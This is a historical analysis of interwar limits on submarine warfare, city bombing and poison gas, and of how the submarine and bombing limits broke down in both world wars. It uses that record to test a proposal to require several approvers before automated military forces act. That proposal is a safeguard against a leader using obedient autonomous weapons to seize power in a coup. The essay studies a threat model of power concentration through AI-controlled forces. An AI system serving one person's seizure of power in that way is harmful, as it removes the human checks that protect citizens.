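# Wartime restraints under rival pressure: why some collapsed, why gas restraint held, and what this shows about rules for approving force

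## What wartime restraints are, and why they are compared with rules on approving force

A wartime restraint is a limit on weapons, targets or places that a state at war observes even though it could break it. Between the two world wars, governments drew up three such limits, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of cities and poison gas. In the Second World War the limits on submarines and bombing collapsed, while gas went unused on most battlefields. Some researchers now want to require several people to approve the use of automated military forces, so that no one person can turn those forces on their own country. But a government at war might drop such a rule as soon as an enemy without one seemed to be gaining from it. The interwar limits came under roughly similar pressure, so the difference in how they fared bears on whether an approval rule would last.

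Wartime restraint means keeping to certain limits, even when the fighting within them is fierce. In a passage on the Korean War that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the economist Thomas Schelling described both sides fighting "with unrepressed fury" while keeping to a few specific limits. A restraint doesn't need a treaty. Rowe points out in *Limited War* that a government can make its limits clear through what its leaders say or simply through what its forces do.

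A limit on weapons rules out using a weapon, such as gas, against any target. A limit on targets protects certain people or objects from weapons that remain lawful against others. A submarine could torpedo a warship on sight, for example, but the interwar rule barred it from doing the same to an ordinary merchant ship. A limit on places rules out attacks on an area even though the enemy benefits from it. Rowe's example is the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina, in which Britain could have struck the Argentine mainland but chose not to. Actual rules often mix these limits, as the interwar draft on bombing did.

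Rival pressure is the incentive to drop a restraint because an enemy gains, or may gain, by not having it. Reciprocity, which may protect a restraint, means keeping a limit on condition that the other side keeps it, and answering a breach with a breach. Reprisal is a narrower legal term. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines it as a breach of the laws of war that is exceptionally considered lawful because it answers an earlier breach by the enemy and aims to end it. The law today always forbids reprisals against civilians, prisoners and the wounded. The threat of reprisal may hold an enemy to a rule, but a government that wants to drop the rule can also claim that its own breach answers someone else's.

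### The three interwar rules

All three rules go back to the Washington Naval Conference of November 1921 to February 1922, where Britain wanted to abolish the submarine. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, its delegate Lord Lee told the others that the submarine's construction made it useless for rescuing even women and children from a sinking ship. The French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations deplored Germany's use of submarines in the First World War, but their countries kept their own.

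The conference settled for a treaty that banned gas and held submarines to the prize rules, which required them to stop and search a merchant ship and bring its people to safety before sinking it. The treaty needed French ratification, and France objected to the submarine provisions, so neither the gas ban nor the submarine rules took effect, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*. A subcommittee concluded that nobody could effectively limit the number of planes or pilots and left the rules of air warfare to a later conference, as Zanders (2025) describes in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

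The submarine rule came back as Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Its text, in lagen.nu's *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930* (1930), put submarines under the same law as surface warships in their dealings with merchant ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop, or actively resisted a search, no warship could sink it before putting passengers, crew and ship's papers in "a place of safety". The ship's own boats counted as such a place only if nearby land, or another vessel able to take people on board, made them safe in the existing sea and weather. A submarine has almost no room for passengers, so a captain who obeyed this clause while hunting alone in mid-ocean could hardly sink a merchant ship at all.

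The rule was about as firm in law as rules of war get. The signatories accepted it as established international law and gave it no expiry date, so it outlived the rest of the 1930 treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In the London Protocol of 6 November 1936, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, together with several British dominions, repeated the rule word for word and invited all other states to join. Germany joined on 23 November. The Soviet Union followed in February 1937, and the UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of parties, shows more than forty states by January 1939.

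At Washington the head of the Italian delegation asked for a clear definition of merchant craft. Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, answered that no term in international law "had been better understood" and that a definition would only confuse it. The texts of 1930 and 1936 contain no definition either. The omission mattered because Germany had argued in the First World War, as Mallison and Mallison explain, that a merchant ship sailing in a naval convoy or under orders to attack submarines was doing a warship's work and had lost its protection. Britain and the United States rejected that argument, but the rule they eventually obtained did not settle the question.

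The air rules never became law. Jurists from the United States, France, Britain, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands drafted them at The Hague between December 1922 and February 1923, and the governments never put them into binding form. Article 22 of the draft, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923* (1923), prohibited bombing for the purpose of terrorising civilians. Article 24 set out what airmen could attack:

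- Legitimate targets were military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and lines of communication or transport in military use.
- Away from the fighting on land, crews could not bomb towns as such. If they could not hit a legitimate target without "undiscriminating bombardment" of civilians, they had to leave it alone.
- Close to the fighting on land, they could bomb a town if they had reason to presume that the military concentration there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

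An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1934 criticized this draft from a practitioner's point of view. The writer objected that nobody had defined "indiscriminate" bombing or the "immediate neighborhood" of land operations, and that the draft restricted airmen more tightly than gunners. A battleship's commander had wide discretion to shell a port, even though his shells would scatter, but the pilot of a seaplane launched from the same ship had to hold back if his bombs would fall indiscriminately on civilians. The writer predicted that rules which hindered the effective use of weapons against legitimate targets were "foredoomed to disobedience in wartime". That prediction looks shrewd for bombing, but gas is a harder case for it, because an army that gives up gas also gives up a way of attacking legitimate targets.

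States renewed the gas ban in June 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which took effect in 1928. Its parties agreed not to use poisonous gases or bacteriological weapons in war, but they could still make and stockpile both. Zanders reports that the League of Nations' military advisers already thought in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war. He describes the Protocol as a contract. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", so a state could still use gas against a non-party or an insurgent group, and could retaliate with gas against a party that had used it first.

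Many governments made the point explicit when they ratified. Britain declared that the Protocol would "cease to be binding" towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it, and France and the Soviet Union attached similar declarations. Under such a condition, called a no-first-use reservation, a state is bound not to use a weapon only until an enemy uses it. *Geneva Protocol*, from the American non-profit NTI, concludes that the reservations and the contractual form made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement with no means of verification. Japan and the United States, two of the main belligerents of the Second World War, were not parties at the time and ratified only in 1970 and 1975. President Roosevelt nonetheless stated in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

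So the rule with the strongest legal standing was not the one that survived. The submarine rule collapsed even though it had no expiry date and bound every major naval power. The gas rule mostly held, although it was a conditional promise with large gaps in its membership. Three cases are too few to show that the law made no difference, and the bombing draft, which had no legal force and failed, fits the view that it did. But the treaty's strength alone did not keep gas out of use.

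### Approval by several people

A force-approval rule is a state's internal rule on who, and how many people, must agree before the state uses force. A simple example from the later history of the gas ban had one approver, the president. In December 1974 Fred Iklé, director of the American arms control agency, told a Senate committee that a standing directive required the president's approval before any use of riot-control agents or chemical herbicides in war.

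The proposal is to involve more than one person in approving force, mainly to prevent coups. It comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They observe that anyone who wants to seize power by force today has to persuade soldiers to take part, and soldiers can refuse. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. If a military replaced many of its soldiers with such weapons, and the weapons obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need anyone's cooperation. This would not require automating the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

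The remedy is to use rules to restore some of the dispersal of power that came from relying on human soldiers. Forethought suggests two ways. One keeps the ordinary chain of command and gives each lower-ranking officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of weapons act together but requires several people to approve their orders before they take effect. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and possibly a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought presents these ideas as preliminary and acknowledges significant uncertainty about which rules would work best.

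They leave a good deal open, including how many people must approve an order and what exactly counts as one. The definition of an order greatly affects how much the rule would hinder military operations. Requiring five signatures for each shot would severely impair an air defence battery, but requiring them to open a campaign, or to send forces into the capital, might interfere very little.

The objection from rival pressure is that requiring approval slows the use of force. Approvers can be asleep, out of contact or dead, and they can say no, which is why their approval is required. An enemy whose forces act on one person's word, or without anyone's approval, has none of these delays. If speed decides battles, a government that keeps the rule risks losing to one that never had it, and a government that expects this will drop the rule early or never adopt it.

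Forethought does not make this argument about approval rules in particular, but it supplies most of the premises. It expects military competition to drive the deployment of autonomous systems even though militaries are naturally cautious about them, and it warns that this pressure could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards. In a hot or cold war that seemed to threaten a country's existence, it says, badly vetted systems might look like "a lesser evil". It also concedes that a power-seeking leader could more easily remove overcautious rules that greatly reduce productivity. That rivals will force the rule out is a plausible inference from these premises, but it depends on how much the rule slows a military down and on whether anyone at home can defend it.

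The report gives three reasons for more hope on that last question. Removing shared decision-making takes power away from other powerful people, who can resist. Safeguards with few drawbacks are harder to argue against. And nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even strong leaders have a reason to want protection. These are arguments about politics in general, and the report does not test them against a war.

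The interwar limits offer such a test, but the analogy is imperfect. Those limits bound enemies to each other, whereas an approval rule binds a government to its own people. British restraint in bombing benefited Germans, and Germany could respond to it. The main beneficiaries of an approval rule are citizens who might otherwise face a coup. A foreign enemy may neither see the rule nor care about it, so reciprocity fits such rules badly. The pressure to abandon the rule also differs, because it can come from the leader the rule exists to restrain. A leader who finds the approvers a nuisance has every reason to exaggerate what the enemy gains from not having them.

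Iklé's testimony suggests that domestic politics can hold a president to a domestic promise. The committee asked whether anything in law would stop a later president from widening the permitted uses of herbicides and riot-control agents. He answered that there would be "no formal legal impediment". He thought a change without the Senate's consent very unlikely, though, because it could have "extremely grave political repercussions", and he did not mention any foreign state as a reason.

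Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an approval rule could last. Histories of submarine warfare, bombing, gas, and the wars in Korea and Vietnam show who decided what and when, though a single war rarely isolates a cause. Comparing these cases can rule out some explanations, and statistical studies of compliance with the laws of war cover many more conflicts in much less detail. Other evidence comes from how states restored limits after wars had broken them. Theoretical work and experiments with people examine reciprocity, or how each side responds to its rival's conduct, in simplified settings. The most direct evidence is the record of actual approval rules, both historical rules that required more than one person's approval and current rules for air strikes and autonomous weapons.

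## Submarine warfare against merchant ships, 1914–1945

Prize rules were developed for surface warships, which had enough guns and armour to stop and search a merchant ship without much danger. A submarine was safe only while hidden. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, points out that a submarine that surfaced to inspect a suspicious ship exposed itself to gunfire and ramming. It also had no sailors to spare to take a captured ship into port, and no room for a merchant crew. Usually the most its captain could do was let the crew take to the lifeboats before he sank the ship.

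On 20 October 1914, the German submarine U-17 stopped the small British steamer *Glitra* off Norway. According to Paul Halpern's chapter in Elleman and Paine's *Commerce Raiding* (2013), the German captain gave the crew ten minutes to leave, sank the ship, towed the lifeboats towards the coast and gave the men directions to land. Less than a week later, another German submarine captain mistook a French liner in the Strait of Dover for a troopship and torpedoed it. The liner was carrying about 2,500 Belgian refugees, and between thirty and forty people died. A captain who stayed submerged avoided the danger of searching a ship, but he had to guess what he was attacking.

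### Germany's campaigns of 1915 and 1916

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its submarines, or U-boats, would sink enemy merchant ships without warning and without providing for the people on board. This became known as unrestricted submarine warfare. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* explains that the German government cited the British blockade as its justification, and that British ships were also flying neutral flags as a disguise. But the navy had been interested in such a campaign before the declaration. In October 1914 Hermann Bauer, who commanded the U-boats in the North Sea, proposed raiding British trade in response to a British minefield near the Channel, which he presented as a breach.

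On an average day in the spring of 1915, Germany had only six U-boats at sea. From March to May, U-boats sank 115 ships totalling 255,000 tons, and Germany lost five boats.

The United States, the most powerful neutral, warned at the outset that it would hold Germany accountable for any loss of American ships or lives. Germany's orders to its U-boat captains then kept changing. On 18 February the navy told them to spare ships under neutral flags, though it would not hold them responsible for mistakes. On 2 April it told them to stop surfacing to check those flags, and on 18 April the government again forbade attacks on neutrals. On 7 May a U-boat sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing about 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg then persuaded the kaiser to forbid attacks on large passenger liners, including British ones.

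That restriction did little to hamper the navy. Sinkings dipped for two months and then climbed past their earlier level, to 182,772 tons in August 1915, partly because Germany had more boats at sea. Halpern also points out that a U-boat carried only a few expensive torpedoes, so captains preferred to sink a freighter with gunfire or explosive charges, which meant surfacing anyway. Britain's essential supplies came mostly in freighters, which the order did not protect.

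But surfacing was becoming more dangerous. That summer the British had some success with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as harmless merchant ships, whose crews uncovered their guns once a U-boat came close. On 19 August the Q-ship *Baralong* sank U-27, and the British killed several of the German crew in disputed circumstances. The same day another U-boat sank the liner *Arabic* without warning, and Americans were among the dead.

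Bethmann Hollweg wanted to avoid a break with Washington. Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the army's general staff, backed him but worried more about the Netherlands joining the war. The kaiser extended the ban to small passenger liners and withdrew U-boats from the waters west of Britain. The navy shifted its effort to the Mediterranean, where fewer Americans travelled. In November 1915, U-boats sank 167,043 tons of shipping, including 152,882 tons in the Mediterranean.

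By early 1916 Falkenhayn had come to share the navy's view, and many British merchant ships carried guns. In March the German government allowed U-boats to sink enemy merchant ships without warning inside the war zone, and outside it if the ships were armed, but U-boats still had to spare passenger liners. On 24 March a U-boat torpedoed the French Channel steamer *Sussex*. Halpern writes that Americans died, but 1914-1918-online reports three Americans injured. President Woodrow Wilson threatened on 20 April to sever diplomatic relations, and four days later Germany ordered its boats in northern waters to follow prize rules again.

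This was the clearest success of neutral pressure in either war, but Germany may have given up less than it appears. Eduard von Capelle, the new head of the Navy Office, apparently thought that U-boats could achieve almost as much under prize rules, and he preferred to delay an unrestricted campaign until the yards had delivered more of them. Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the main fleet, disagreed and recalled his U-boats rather than expose them to the risks of stopping ships. The naval staff sent them out again in October against his wishes. In the last months of 1916 they torpedoed only about a fifth of their victims without warning and sank most of the rest by gunfire.

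### The decision of January 1917

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff opposed the leading submarine enthusiasts when he became chief of the naval staff in 1915, but he later joined them. On 22 December 1916 he set out the case for unrestricted warfare in a long memorandum. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* examines it from the German records. A banker, an economics professor and two grain merchants wrote most of it. They reckoned that Britain could draw on 10.75 million tons of shipping. They predicted that U-boats would sink 600,000 tons a month for four months and 500,000 a month after that, and that fear would drive another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping off the seas. They expected Britain to lose 39 per cent of its available shipping and sue for peace within five months.

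Holtzendorff accepted that the United States would probably enter the war, but he did not expect its troops or money to arrive in time. He thought that if the war lasted beyond the autumn of 1917, the exhaustion of all sides would be "fatal for us". Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who now ran the army, agreed with him. On 9 January 1917 the kaiser, the chancellor and the commanders decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February.

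The forecast of sinkings was good. Losses rose from 328,391 tons in January to 520,412 in February and 860,334 in April, and Herwig puts the monthly average for the first four months at 629,862. The jump of more than half between January and February gives only a rough idea of how much prize rules had limited German sinkings, because the navy may have had extra boats ready for the start of the campaign.

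The forecast of how the sinkings would affect Britain was wrong. The British government ploughed up grassland, stretched wheat flour with other grains and gave food priority on its remaining ships. Herwig notes that four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed. From the spring, the navy gathered merchant ships into escorted convoys, which Holtzendorff had dismissed as easy targets. Only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost. The United States declared war on 6 April. Germany had started the campaign with 111 boats, about 32 on patrol at any time, although a 1914 naval study had called for at least 222.

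Germany gave way to the American threat of April 1916 but defied much the same threat in January 1917. Its estimate of the alternatives had changed in between. By January it had twice as many U-boats as in March 1916, its generals saw no better way to win, and its admirals had persuaded them that Britain would give in before American soldiers arrived. Neutral pressure seems to have worked while Germany expected only a modest gain from defying it.

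The decision also needed the agreement of several people, though more by political habit than by any fixed rule. Bethmann Hollweg held the navy back for nearly two years, while he had the support of the kaiser and, at times, the army. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, attacked Holtzendorff's statistics three times in the second half of 1916. But the objectors argued over the navy's tonnage tables, and once the army changed sides, the chancellor gave way too. The need for agreement delayed the campaign and narrowed it several times, but could not stop it once nearly everyone with power wanted it.

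### The German orders of 1939 and 1940

Within about a year of the London Protocol, submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning in the Spanish Civil War. The leading European powers other than Germany and Italy then agreed at Nyon to counter-attack any submarine that did this and, if possible, destroy it (Robertson, *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*). Germany entered the Second World War with a prize ordinance that followed the Protocol almost word for word, according to Karl Dönitz, who commanded its U-boats.

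Hours after Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, Fritz-Julius Lemp, commanding U-30, broke the rules by sinking the British passenger ship *Athenia* without warning west of the Hebrides. Sanger's *Why Don't We Remember Athenia, Part 5* reports that more than 90 per cent of those aboard survived, but 30 Americans died. Lemp's orders forbade attacks on passenger ships, and he said that he had taken her for a warship. Sanger's *Lemp's Fatal Decision* links those orders to the fear of Erich Raeder, head of the German navy, that another *Lusitania* would turn world opinion against Germany. According to *German Naval Warfare*, a 1947 press report on captured documents, neither Hitler nor the naval staff knew what had happened until the boat came home. The government denied responsibility. The sinking is therefore evidence that one captain could easily break the rule, but not that Germany planned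 to discard it.

The German command then loosened the rule in steps, while Britain armed its merchant ships and used them to report submarines.

| Date | Country | Order or measure |
|---|---|---|
| From September 1939 | Britain | Arms merchant ships, following a handbook of 1938, sails many in convoy and orders them to report submarines by radio |
| September 1939 | Germany | Permits attacks on merchant ships that sail in convoy, refuse to stop, or use their radios on sighting a submarine |
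| 21 September | Germany | Orders attacks on all ships, neutrals included, that sail the English Channel at night without lights |
| 1 October | Britain | Announces that merchant ships have orders to ram U-boats if possible |
| 17 October | Germany | Orders attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, because it expects them to resist |
| 24 November | Germany | Warns neutrals that their ships can no longer count on safety around the British Isles and the French coast |
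| 1 January 1940 | Germany | Orders attacks on all Greek merchant ships around the British Isles, and on ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
| 6 January | Germany | Orders attacks on all ships in a defined part of the North Sea |
| 18 January | Germany | Permits sinking without warning near enemy coasts wherever it could pretend that a mine was responsible, but exempts American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |

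British measures reasonably explain the orders against British ships. A merchant captain who radios a submarine's position is helping to hunt it, and a U-boat commander who surfaces beside a ship that has orders to ram may not survive. But these measures cannot explain the orders against neutrals, since a Greek freighter, for example, was no more dangerous to a U-boat after 1 January than before. Germany also exempted the powerful states whose hostility it most wanted to avoid, and its pretence about mines makes sense only if the government still feared blame.

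Dönitz also abandoned the other half of the rule, the duty towards the people on board. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Direct Examination of Doenitz* reproduces his order to commanders: "Do not rescue any men; do not take them along".

### The American order of December 1941

The United States had opposed attacks on private shipping for most of its history. Crawford, a historian at the US Navy's history office, traces the American campaign to protect private property at sea from the War of Independence to its abandonment on 7 December 1941. According to Holland's review of *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted warfare two hours after the first Japanese strike on Pearl Harbor, without consulting anyone. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, followed about two and a half hours later. HistoryNet's review of the book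 gives the time of his order as 5:52 p.m. in Washington and the text as "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare." Stark had just met President Roosevelt briefly and may have mentioned the order, but Holland reports no evidence that they discussed the policy.

Orders issued that fast had to come from earlier planning. In 1919 a panel of American submarine officers wrote that cutting Japan's sea communications was the quickest way to defeat it. Before the war, naval officers planned an unrestricted campaign while lawyers and the Naval War College were still debating what the navy's legal instructions should allow. The military and the Roosevelt administration came to treat War Plan Orange, the US plan for war against Japan, as a rehearsal for a nearly certain war, according to a 2016 review of *Execute Against Japan* in *Japan Review*.

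The submarine crews did not know about the planning. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt 2009), the book that all these reviews discuss, quotes a submarine captain who found the order "as startling as the Japanese attack" because he and his colleagues had prepared for an "orthodox" war. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authority to break the rule. But the navy never changed its printed instructions, and the April 1944 edition still bound submarines to the 1930 treaty.

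Faulty torpedoes spoiled many attacks until October 1943, but the campaign was a clear military success. By the end of the war, American submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling 4,779,902 tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons. The loss of shipping stopped nearly all oil shipments from Southeast Asia by early 1945 and contributed to hunger among civilians and starvation among soldiers overseas. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that lost shipping was the greatest cause of defeat.

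The navy dropped the old limit without setting a new one. Slade Cutter, one of its most successful captains, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, was disgusted, and asked Admiral Charles Lockwood what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. In January 1943 Dudley Morton, commanding the *Wahoo*, had ordered his crew to fire on lifeboats and men in the water after sinking the transport *Buyo Maru*. He reasoned that every soldier who reached shore might kill an American. Many of the men were captured Indian soldiers of the British army, and 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died in the sinking and its aftermath. Few captains followed Morton's example, but nobody censured him. Holwitt holds the navy partly responsible, because its commanders never defined the limits of unrestricted warfare.

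### Three readings of the collapse

Many naval officers thought the rule impossible to keep. The governments at the 1922 Washington conference took a similar view. Robertson shows that in their treaty, which France then blocked, they recognised "the practical impossibility" of using submarines against trade without breaking the law, and so banned that use altogether. Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant in the US Navy, argued in 1935 that states would have to abandon the rules whatever the treaties required.

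Submarines could follow some limits on attacking merchant ships, though. In 1915 and 1916, German captains sank hundreds of thousands of tons of shipping while stopping most of their targets first. They followed something closer to a duty to warn a ship and let its crew reach the boats. The Protocol's stricter condition on lifeboats would have ruled out many of those sinkings. A navy with enough reason to keep a looser rule might have tolerated it, although the figures for early 1917 suggest that this would have meant sinking less shipping.

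Each side's defences also made the rule steadily more dangerous for the other to follow, even if neither government wanted it to fail. The British had good reason to arm ships that U-boats were sinking, and the Germans had good reason not to surface beside armed ships. This explains the German orders of September and October 1939 against British ships well. It explains much less about 1917, when Holtzendorff based his case mainly on tonnage and wheat, and nothing about the attacks on Greek ships. The explanation is weakest for the Pacific. Hart and Stark gave their orders before any Japanese merchant crew had rammed, shot at or reported an American submarine, so at most they could have expected such resistance.

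The Pacific campaign fits a simpler explanation, that the United States dropped the rule because it stood to gain. Japan depended on imported oil and food, as American officers had known for two decades, and war removed the main reason for holding back. Holwitt describes the American campaign as "without provocation", apparently meaning that it was not a response to any Japanese breach of the submarine rule. One argument for the campaign is that Japan's military had requisitioned almost two-thirds of the merchant fleet and was using those ships for military work, but the American order did not distinguish them from the rest. Britain, which had wanted to abolish submarines, made its own exception on 8 May 1940, when it announced that it would sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway.

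Expected gain therefore seems the best explanation for the two largest decisions, in January 1917 and December 1941. The German records are good evidence of motive in 1917 because they include what the participants told one another before they knew the result. They still need careful reading, because Holtzendorff was trying to win an argument, and Herwig finds that Holtzendorff's supporters also wanted revenge for the blockade, a role for the idle navy, or a way to avoid another winter of war. The participants' memoirs are weaker evidence because, as Gay cautions, they were written after the defeat.

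Even when the motives are known, we cannot be sure what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. For example, the order of 17 October 1939 came sixteen days after Britain announced its instructions to ram, and the German navy justified it by the resistance it expected. But *German Naval Warfare* reports that Hitler had restrained the U-boats while he hoped that Britain and France would accept the conquest of Poland, and relaxed the ban on attacking passenger ships once he lost that hope. Poland fell in early October. If Britain had left its merchant ships unarmed, the order might have come a little later, or in the same week with a different justification.

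## The bombing of cities, 1923–1945

The limit on bombing cities started out weaker than the submarine rule because governments never turned the draft rules of 1923 into law. Yet for the first eight months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not bomb each other's cities. That restraint broke down over about two years, and historians still disagree about who ended it.

### The interwar talks

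In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster. Holman (2010), in *World police for world peace*, connects this fear to the theory of the "knock-out blow", which P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, had popularised ten years earlier. According to the theory, hundreds or thousands of bombers could attack a country's cities without warning, break civilian morale and force the government to surrender within days or weeks. Anyone who believed this had good reason to want a ban on bombers but also good reason not to rely on one, since a country that disarmed and was then cheated might lose the war before it could build any bombers.

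Civil aircraft made a ban on bombers look easy to evade. Groves had warned that if states scrapped their air forces, a country with many airliners could load them with bombs, and Britain had fewer airliners than its continental rivals. Plans to abolish bombers therefore grew to include airlines. At the Disarmament Conference in Geneva, several governments, including those of France and Spain, proposed an international air force or international control of civil aviation. A British committee wanted a single company, World Airways, to own every civil aircraft and aerodrome. Philip Noel Baker, a British internationalist, suggested a League of Nations force of about a thousand fighters to shoot down any airliner that a government had turned into a bomber. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at Britain's Air Ministry, objected that no state would let the League decide questions of war and peace. His objection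 is understandable, because banning one weapon now required something close to a European government.

Britain also wanted to keep some of its bombers, which it was using to put down revolts in Iraq and elsewhere. At Geneva it tried to reserve aircraft for "police purposes in certain outlying regions". Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira (2020), in *Governing from Above*, a history of bombing and international law, calls this attempt the final blow to air disarmament. That probably gives the colonies too much weight, since Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933 and the problem of civil aircraft would have remained. But colonial bombing helped shape the Royal Air Force (RAF). Its leaders justified bombing villages by its "moral effect", meaning the fear and disruption it caused, and they expected bombing to have much the same effect in Europe.

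Governments agreed on principles more easily than on definitions. In June 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told parliament that airmen must not attack civilians deliberately, must aim only at identifiable military objectives, and must take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League's Assembly adopted nearly the same words that September. But governments had not agreed on what counted as a military objective, and munitions workers were especially hard to classify.

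A British committee under William Malkin, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, tried to avoid the problem by setting distance limits. Outside territory that an invader had occupied, aircraft could bomb troops, depots and supply columns within fifty miles of their own side's forces. Within ten miles, they could bomb anything that artillery could lawfully shell. This came close to a bright line, a limit simple enough for both sides to see at once whether anyone has crossed it. It would have ruled out long-range attacks on factories. It also suited Britain, which had a weaker air force than Germany and feared for London, but the government dropped the idea by January 1939, when officials thought an international agreement extremely unlikely. Britain had already rejected German proposals of 1935 and 1936 to confine bombing to the combat zone, and Bomber Command, the RAF's bombing force, had begun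 planning for aircraft that would fly only at night.

### Eight months of restraint

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise publicly that they would not bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities. All the major powers replied favourably. Britain and France declared that they would attack only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word".

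The Luftwaffe, the German air force, bombed Warsaw that month. The German government considered the city a defended stronghold and therefore a lawful target. Britain did not retaliate. According to *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the US Air Force based mainly on published histories, the British Air Staff suggested bombing the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, while the Germans were still fighting in Poland, but Chamberlain's government refused. In October the Cabinet decided that Britain should not be the first to "take the gloves off" while its air force was weaker than Germany's. It would consider attacking the Ruhr only if Germany invaded Belgium or killed large numbers of civilians from the air in an Allied country.

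Britain's Chief of the Air Staff told his minister that he felt sure the restriction "will not last very long". In mid-October an air marshal argued that after Poland no promise bound Britain any longer and that its conduct was "governed entirely by expediency". Sallagar thinks Hitler also held back for practical reasons. The Luftwaffe had no bases close enough to Britain, Hitler wanted to save terror raids for an enemy already near defeat, and he hoped Britain would make peace. Neither side was giving up much that it wanted to do that winter. The fall of France changed this by giving Germany airfields on the Channel and leaving Britain with almost no way to attack Germany except from the air.

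### Rotterdam, London and Berlin

Germany invaded the Low Countries and France on 10 May 1940, and Winston Churchill became prime minister the same day. On 14 May German bombers destroyed much of central Rotterdam. The German army had asked for an air attack to support its assault on the city, but by the time the bombers arrived the Dutch were negotiating a surrender. General Schmidt, the German commander there, fired red flares to turn the aircraft back, but at least half the crews missed or ignored them. Residents reported 30,000 civilian casualties, while Sallagar puts the number of dead at 980.

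On 15 May the British Cabinet approved attacks on the Ruhr. Ninety-six bombers took off that night, and only twenty-four crews claimed to have found their targets.

Sallagar follows the British official histories in treating Rotterdam as the trigger. The Italian volume *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* disputes this, holding that the Cabinet's files clearly show that the military collapse in France prompted the decision, with German troops about to occupy the Channel coast. Sallagar also thinks that Britain would have begun such attacks sooner or later, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The invasion of Belgium had already met one of the Cabinet's conditions, but Churchill's ministers still hesitated for several days. The false reports from Rotterdam may therefore have affected the timing of the decision more than its substance.

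The bombing of London began partly by mistake. In August the Luftwaffe was trying to destroy the RAF so that Germany could invade Britain, or at least threaten to. Hitler's directive of 1 August forbade terror attacks on cities without his express permission. But on the night of 24 August about a dozen German aircraft bombed London, though their targets were aircraft factories and oil tanks outside the centre. The British assumed the attack was deliberate, and RAF bombers flew to Berlin the next night. Churchill later wrote that the War Cabinet was "much in the mood to hit back, to raise the stakes".

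The RAF raided Berlin again on 28 August, and by 30 August Hitler had given permission for an all-out attack on London. On 4 September he promised "hundredfold vengeance", and three days later the Luftwaffe sent about 300 bombers by day and 250 by night, killing roughly a thousand people. By the end of the year, bombing had killed 13,596 people in Greater London.

German planners had thought of calling their attacks reprisals well before August, so the sequence was not simply the chain of reprisals it appears to be. On 30 June General Alfred Jodl, one of Hitler's closest military advisers, wrote a memorandum on defeating Britain that recommended "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals". Sallagar's comment that Britain had not yet given Germany any occasion for reprisals isn't quite right, because British bombers had been attacking the Ruhr for six weeks. Still, Jodl was planning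 the pretext along with the attacks. If the RAF had stayed away from Berlin, Hitler could probably have found another pretext.

Sallagar suggests that Hitler chose that moment because he wanted a spectacular act to cover the failure of his invasion threat. This is an informed guess, since Sallagar found no record of Hitler discussing the decision with advisers.

### From oil plants to city centres

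The British change was slower, and documents record much more of it.

| Date | What the RAF's orders and plans allowed or emphasised |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Military forces and bases, in the narrowest sense |
| 15 May 1940 | Oil plants and railways in the Ruhr, under a wider rule that targets should be "as closely related as possible" to military establishments |
| 20 June 1940 | Oil and transport, and also German forests, which crews could set on fire |
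| 30 October 1940 | Oil plants in good conditions, and otherwise objectives in large towns, with instructions to start fires and hinder the firefighters |
| July 1941 | Heavy attacks on working-class and industrial districts of selected towns |
| 14 February 1942 | The morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers |

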